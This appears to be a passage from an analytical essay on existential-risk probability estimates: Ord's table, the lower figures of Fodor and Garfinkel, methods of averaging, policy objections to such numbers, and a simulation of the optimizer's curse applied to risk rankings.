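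Fodor's method also makes the result very sensitive to small changes. He began with words and turned "unlikely" into 10%. If he had turned it into 30%, which many people would also call unlikely, his answer would have been 1.35%, or 27 times higher. He also treated the steps as roughly independent, but Shah pointed out that an AI that overpowered everyone would probably have taken people by surprise, in which case they were less likely to have aligned it first. Fodor said that nobody should take his estimates very seriously, and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

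Events have since weakened one part of Fodor's critique. He listed deep limitations of the AI methods of 2020, such as working best where there was a clear score to maximise, as in video games. Shah bet that they would work well without such a score within five years, and in March 2023 he pointed to ChatGPT as proof. But this is mainly evidence about whether people will build general AI, and Fodor had already accepted Ord's 50% estimate for that.

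Fodor used the same method for engineered pandemics. He gave a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible. If it is, he gave a 10% chance that people learn to make it within a century, then 20% that someone makes and releases it, 10% that public health measures fail everywhere and 10% that medicine also fails. The product is 0.0002%, less than one ten-thousandth of Ord's figure. Fodor's main reason for doubt was the number of deaths required. If about 7,000 survivors could keep the species going, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people, directly or indirectly. The deadliest strain of Ebola kills around 90% of those it infects.

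Aird replied that Fodor was estimating the risk of extinction, while Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe. He did not think this explained much of the gap, because Ord was fairly optimistic that survivors would rebuild. But a reader less optimistic than Ord about recovery could accept everything Fodor wrote about extinction and still end up closer to Ord's number.

### Garfinkel's lower estimate

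Garfinkel gave his range of 0.1% to 1% in July 2020, while answering forum questions about a podcast interview. He had once found the classic arguments for AI risk more convincing, and his estimate had since fallen by about a factor of ten. He thought the new figure was on the low side for people working on AI safety, but "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern".

He said AI was the only row of Ord's table that he meaningfully disagreed with. He would probably have lowered the other human-caused risks too, because killing virtually everyone seems very hard and history suggests that civilisations recover. Several complex civilisations arose independently, and people rebuilt after the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome. He added that he had not thought enough about recovery or future biological weapons to be firm about this.

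Aird added the estimate to the database and told Garfinkel that it was the second lowest he had seen, after Fodor's. He stressed that he did not mean people should distrust an estimate because it differs from the others. He also asked which kind of AI catastrophe accounted for the remaining risk, or whether it just reflected a general sense that something so powerful could go badly wrong.

Another reader suggested as a rule of thumb that people who accept the classic arguments should put the risk around 10%, and people who reject them around 1%. Garfinkel found this reasonable, but noted that fully accepting the arguments might justify a figure well above 10%. He believed Ord had reached 10% by weighing different views. If so, Ord's figure is already a kind of average, so its agreement with other averages is less impressive than it looks.

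### Can the estimates be averaged?

An unnamed editor added columns to a May 2020 copy of Aird's database that convert eight estimates of total risk to a common period of a hundred years. For a probability P over T years, the yearly risk is p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), and the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − p)^100. The eight estimates come from Ord, the 2008 survey, the philosophers William MacAskill and John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees, the forecasting site Metaculus, and Wells and Simpson, who wrote mathematical treatments of human survival.

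| Estimator | Original estimate | Converted to 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 1% existential risk this century | 1.25% |
| Metaculus | 1% chance that no humans are alive in 2100 | 1.25% |
| Leslie | At least 30% risk of extinction within 500 years | 6.9% |
| Ord | 17% existential risk by 2120 | 17.0% |
| Simpson | 0.2% risk of global catastrophe each year | 18.1% |
| 2008 survey | 19% risk of extinction by 2100 | 20.5% |
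| Wells | 0.3–0.4% risk of extinction each year | 29.6% |
| Rees | At best an even chance that civilisation survives the century | 51.1% |

The mean of the last column is 18.2% and the median is 17.6%, both very near Ord's figure. Another common way of averaging is to turn each of the eight probabilities into odds, multiply the odds together, take the eighth root and turn the result back into a probability. This geometric mean of odds gives more influence to very low estimates, and here it is about 11%.

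The choice of inputs matters as well. The Metaculus figure is the forecasters' median, and using their mean of 8% instead raises the geometric result from 11% to 14%. Leaving out Rees, who was writing about the survival of civilisation, not extinction, lowers the ordinary mean from 18.2% to 13.5%. Leslie's "at least 30%" is a minimum, but the conversion treats it as his best guess.

The formula also assumes the risk is the same every year, which few of these people believed. It converts Leslie's 30% over five centuries to 6.9% per century. If he thought the danger lay mostly in the next hundred years, as Ord does, his figure for this century should be closer to 30%. Ordinary people do not seem to assume a constant yearly risk either. In a survey of 395 Americans that Aird listed but left out of his main sheet, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% within 50 years and 5% within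 100. At a constant yearly risk, 1% within 50 years would imply only 2% within 100.

A larger collection of estimates would not remove the errors they share. Suppose n people estimate the same risk, each person's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of their average is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. With eight independent estimators, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to an eighth of σ². If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.56σ², so the eight estimates give less information than two independent ones would, and adding more estimators could never bring it below 0.5σ². Nobody has measured ρ for these estimates, but it is probably well above zero, because the estimators had read many of the same books and often knew one another.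 The formula also assumes that people are as likely to be too high as too low. If they all lean towards pessimism, the average will too. The fact that 18.2% is close to Ord's 17% is therefore weak evidence that Ord was right.

### Later figures

In his February 2024 talk, Ord described the direction in which the risks had changed but gave no new numbers. He judged nuclear risk to be higher after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for reducing nuclear risk had withdrawn. Ord rounds so coarsely that even a doubling of the risk would leave his printed figure at 1 in 1,000. He thought the change in pandemic risk was mixed, since Covid had exposed weak institutions but had also led to vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years.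 For AI, competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk, but governments had begun to take it seriously.

Ord thought climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less probable. In the comments, a reader pointed out that scientists now expected worse damage at any given temperature, and Ord replied that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate as well.

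The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. One critic who replied to Ord's talk noted that 10 of its 161 forecasters (four experts and six superforecasters) put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at exactly zero. The critic assumed they meant a tiny number. Such answers also complicate averaging, because a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other 160 people said. It hardly affects the median.

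Some prominent researchers have given figures for AI risk well above Ord's. *The Problem*, a document that calls for an aggressive policy response to advanced AI, quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He said he would advise governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. Hinton's 10% implies a higher risk than Ord's 10%, because it covers only extinction and a fifth of the time. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 10% would be about 2% in any 20 years.

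More recently, Nielsen (2025) looked for the reasons behind such disagreements in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that many people dismiss the danger of superintelligent AI because they find it implausible that an AI would go rogue. He thinks the more basic danger is the power such systems would give to whoever has them, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. Fodor's 0.05% estimate leaves out that danger, so a reader could accept every step of Fodor's argument and still think the total risk from AI is much higher.

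## Should such estimates guide decisions?

Aird gave six reasons to distrust the numbers he had collected. There is no past human extinction to learn from. Many of the estimates were quick guesses. Most came from people who worry about existential risk more than others do, so the collection may be too pessimistic. Many of these people had also read one another's work. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that forecasts are often unreliable even a few years ahead, and Ord's estimates cover a hundred years. Finally, it was often unclear what a number was meant to measure.

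Aird nevertheless wanted people to use the estimates and to produce more of them. In a June 2020 talk, he reached that conclusion by ruling out the alternatives.

### The case for stating numbers

One alternative is to have no view on which risks are more likely. Aird called this "a really, really terrible option", because someone with a billion dollars to spend would then have no way to choose between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The donor does need a way to choose, but the choice could rest partly on how easily people can reduce each risk, and it need not start from a number.

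Another option is to ignore the experts and trust one's own beliefs. Aird thought this merely terrible, since ignoring experts usually goes badly and one's own beliefs have most of the same faults as expert estimates. This part of his argument is weaker. In the database post, signed MichaelA, he admitted that he knew of no direct evidence that experts judge such extreme outcomes better than other people, and that Tetlock's work gave some reason to doubt it. There is still good reason to read the experts' arguments, but less reason to adopt their numbers.

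The last alternative is to use only words. Aird gave the example of saying there is "only a remote possibility" of extinction through nuclear war this century. That could mean a 1 in a billion chance, which a donor can safely ignore, or a 1 in 100 chance. With about eight billion people alive, the first means eight expected deaths and the second 80 million. Aird is right that nobody can set priorities without knowing which probability the speaker meant.

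His talk left out a middle way. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, discuss ranges and words with fixed meanings. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 0 to 10%. This is clearer than "remote", but it would cover every individual risk in Ord's table.

A numerical range can be more exact, but readers often misuse it. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They warn that policymakers and journalists tend to replace a range with its midpoint or one of its ends. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the low end would mean a 0.1% chance of such a war in a century and the midpoint a 97% chance. Other readers decide they can ignore the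 risk because so little is known about it. Rowe and Beard conclude instead that the danger deserves more attention if research cannot rule out 7% a year.

### Whether intuition does better

Aird had already argued, in a January 2020 post published as MichaelA, that many objections to numerical estimates apply equally to judgments made without numbers. His best example of intuition beating a model came from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant felt so uneasy in a burning house that he ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed. He credited extrasensory perception, but Klein questioned him and found that the room had been hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire should have made it, because the fire was in the basement below. A model built on the spot would probably have left out how quiet the room was.

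Intuition is trustworthy only where the same cues keep leading to the same results and people get quick, clear feedback on their mistakes. Firefighters work under these conditions, but nobody predicting human extinction does, so there is little reason to prefer a gut feeling to an explicit estimate of that risk.

Aird was less sure about overconfidence. A figure can make a guess look like a measurement, but people are also overconfident about their hunches. Someone who uses numbers can at least give a wide range, test how much the answer changes with each assumption, and work out which further research would be most useful. He conceded that anchoring is probably worse with numbers, especially published ones, and that caveats would not fully prevent it.

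### Anchors, cascades and lost caveats

Anchoring may strongly affect estimates of existential risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was then 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The respondents were not experts, and the follow-up changed both the examples and the format, but at least one of the two medians must be far off.

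Aird hoped that a large collection would "throw anchors in many directions", so that their effects would partly cancel out. They will cancel only if some anchors are too low and others too high. Anchors from a group of unusually worried people may all bias readers in the same direction, and so may the format, since the database lists every estimate as a percentage. Aird's other hope, that readers would see how much experts disagree, was more secure. A reader who sees 0.05% and 50% for AI on the same sheet learns of the disagreement, whatever the true risk is.

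He also worried about information cascades, in which people mistake copied judgments for independent evidence. titotal imagines a prominent researcher who guesses 5% for some new danger. Colleagues give similar estimates, and newcomers defer to the apparent consensus. If the first researcher had guessed 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

In a later comment on the database post, Aird added a drawback he wished he had discussed from the start, "hedge drift", in which a claim loses its caveats as it spreads. He admitted that his spreadsheet draws attention to people's numbers and away from their exact wording and its context. In a column of percentages, Christiano's "random number" looks as reliable as any other. Rowe and Beard describe a related problem, in which someone produces a figure for one purpose and others use it for another. The economist Nicholas Stern needed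 a probability of extinction to decide how much weight to give future generations in economic calculations, a different purpose from ranking dangers.

Aird thought it possible that the database was worse than having no public estimates. But the realistic alternative was a handful of scattered figures that people quoted as the final word, and he expected that to produce more anchoring and overconfidence than the database would. He also saw the database as a step towards a larger set of independent and better-made estimates. This is a reasonable defence of collecting existing numbers, but a weaker defence of asking people to invent new ones.

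### The objection from public policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept most of Aird's reasons for distrusting such estimates but draw a harsher conclusion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk from similar past events, as a car insurer does. For extinction through AI, the candidates include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps estimate how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should occur. But AI risk depends on technology and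 politics, and nobody has such a theory for those. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which critics call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose participants spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the graph. Few people changed their minds, even though participants were paid to persuade others. Estimates of other risks can also disagree widely, even when they are based on a model. Beard and colleagues' review of methods cites two estimates of the risk that influenza experiments will start a pandemic, which differ by more than seven orders of magnitude despite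 using the same simple model.

A good record of forecasting elections is almost no evidence of whether someone overrates very rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling from their scores which forecaster is better. Under the Brier score, another common method, it would take about a trillion. The example does not show that anyone's estimate for AI is too high, because Narayanan and Kapoor assume in it that the true risk is tiny.

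They also give reasons to expect exaggerated estimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, because someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. So a forecaster with only a vague range in mind does better to report the upper part of it.

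Numerical estimates avoid the ambiguity that Aird found in "a remote possibility", but people may still not understand how large a risk is, even when the number is accurate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which is higher than Ord's estimate for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aird less than they seem to, because they are writing about governments, which must justify restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. They don't object to forecasts as research, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them useful. Aird's talk was for donors and people choosing careers, who don't have to justify their decisions to the public. The two sides do differ about surveys, since Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore averages of researchers'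 guesses, whereas Aird thinks people should take the guesses into account while remembering how poor they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and avoid restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make existential risk worse. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should not have to work well if the risk is high. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a government that adopts only measures worth having at negligible risk is acting as if the risk were negligible whenever a policy has significant drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection by arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, but that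 principle is about how governments should behave and gives no evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

Part of the dispute comes from treating all uses of a probability alike. Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses. *Predicting* a catastrophe, for instance to compare the costs and benefits of preventing it, requires an accurate figure. *Prioritising* may require only knowing which of two dangers is more likely. *Coordinating* different groups may require only a rough upper or lower limit that everyone can accept. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) again stress in *Existential Risk Assessment* that the appropriate kind of claim depends on the context.

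By this standard, Ord's table could help someone choose between AI and asteroids even if it could not help a country decide how much to spend on AI safety. His figure for AI is 100,000 times his figure for asteroids, so their order would be wrong only if he had overestimated that ratio more than 100,000-fold. But as Aird warned, the ranking does not show what a donor's money would achieve. There is also reason to doubt the ranking itself.

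### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse, one of the seven objections in Aird's January 2020 post, makes the top estimate in a ranking likely to be too high even if the estimator has no general bias. In June 2026 titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, tried to measure this effect for lists like Ord's. The blogger's simulation has four steps:

1. Draw 100 threats at random. Their true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of one in ten million, so a threat ten times as dangerous is ten times as rare.
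2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.
3. Find the threat with the highest estimate and divide that estimate by its true probability.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000. In one run the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, when its true probability was 0.00002%.

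This result is large because the errors vary much more than most of the true probabilities do. Among 100 random errors, the largest is typically about two and a half standard deviations above the average, which here is a factor of about 100,000. Most of the true probabilities are within a factor of ten of one another, so the most overestimated threat usually gets the highest estimate.

With only 10 threats, the median overestimate fell to a factor of around 1,000. Ord published estimates for only about 10, but titotal argues that dangers he considered and dismissed should count too, because a different error might have put them on the list. Even when the simulated researcher underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the estimate for the top threat was still more than ten times too high.

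The most popular reply came from dan.pandori, who thought the settings fully explained the result. The true risks covered only about two orders of magnitude, which seemed far too few, while the errors covered about eight. titotal then tried an exponent of 1.5, which spreads out the true risks, and errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The median overestimate was still more than 100.

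### What the result depends on

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how the settings produce these numbers. Let α be the exponent of the power law and σ the standard deviation of the errors in orders of magnitude. Away from the minimum, the best guess at the true probability is lower than the estimate by

(α − 1) × 2.3 × σ² orders of magnitude

Small risks are much more common than large ones, so a high estimate is more likely to come from a small risk that someone overrated than from a large risk that someone judged correctly.

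| Exponent α | Error σ | Divide the estimate by about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 390 |
| 2 | 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The first row would push almost any estimate below the model's minimum of one in ten million, so in practice the best guess ends up just above that minimum, almost regardless of the researcher's estimate. The last row is close to Ord's stated margin, since half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3. The curse can therefore be trivial or overwhelming depending on σ, and because the formula squares σ, even modest disagreements about it greatly change the size of the curse.

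titotal based σ on how widely experts' answers spread in surveys. This is a sensible starting point, but an imperfect one. Errors that everyone shares do not show up in the spread, so the true errors could be larger. On the other hand, people who answer different questions or use different definitions add to the spread without being wrong. The model also treats errors for different threats as independent, and titotal expects that allowing for correlation would weaken the curse.

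The assumed distribution of true risks has even less support. Earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but those laws compare large and small events of one kind, not different dangers such as AI and volcanoes. titotal acknowledges this and says the power law is where the argument is most likely to fail. With the original settings, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk of 1% or more. A commenter called Jack_S objected that the model leaves out serious dangers by assumption and has no step for learning from evidence. Changing the minimum would shift all the true risks up or down, but no data show what the minimum should be.

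Another commenter, Jim Buhler, asked where such a starting assumption could come from. Someone who hears that a new health programme is amazingly effective can compare it with many earlier programmes, most of which were not amazing. There is no similar set of potentially world-ending technologies whose actual danger is known.

The model also assumes that nobody has yet corrected the estimates. But a credence should already weigh the evidence against how rarely such disasters happen. If Ord had already lowered his figures for that reason, applying titotal's factor would correct for it twice. titotal looked for existential risk researchers who made an explicit correction and found none. By contrast, the charity evaluator GiveWell cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight because it relied heavily on a single trial. Researchers may adjust informally, but titotal doubts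 that they adjust by the right amount. That doubt is fair, although an informal correction could also be too large.

### Whether the curse changes the ranking

In a January 2020 post, Aird wrote that the optimizer's curse should make people less certain of their ranking of options but should not change it. The researcher Ozzie Gooen and another commenter questioned this, and Aird corrected the post within three days. He now wrote that the curse often leaves the best choice unchanged, but that another option may be best if the top estimate is more uncertain than the others and nobody has allowed for that.

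Six years later, titotal's simulations fit the revised view. The commenter MaxReith pointed out that when all the errors are equally large, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the most dangerous one. However, it is much less dangerous than it looks. titotal then made half of the 100 threats "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and half "speculative", with errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one.

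Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If he also considered his AI estimate much more uncertain, titotal argues, he could reasonably have concluded that nuclear war was the greater danger. This argument depends on the same doubtful settings as before, but it is a more useful warning than the factor of 60,000 because it gives readers reason to be most suspicious of high estimates where the evidence is thinnest. That applies to the two catch-all rows in Ord's table at least as much as to AI.

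titotal concludes that it would be "straight up crazy" to put all one's effort into fighting a single existential risk. The curse alone does not establish that. MaxReith considered a case in which many people each choose one danger to work on. If the thousandth person to work on a danger helps as much as the first, spreading people out does no better on average than sending everyone to the danger with the highest estimate. If each extra person helps less than the one before, spreading them out is better. Jack_S added that uncertainty can even be a reason to choose a speculative danger, since good research on it might change what many other people decide to do. Aird's donor would therefore need to know how quickly the benefits of extra money decline, and how much research could still reveal about each risk. Ord's table gives neither.
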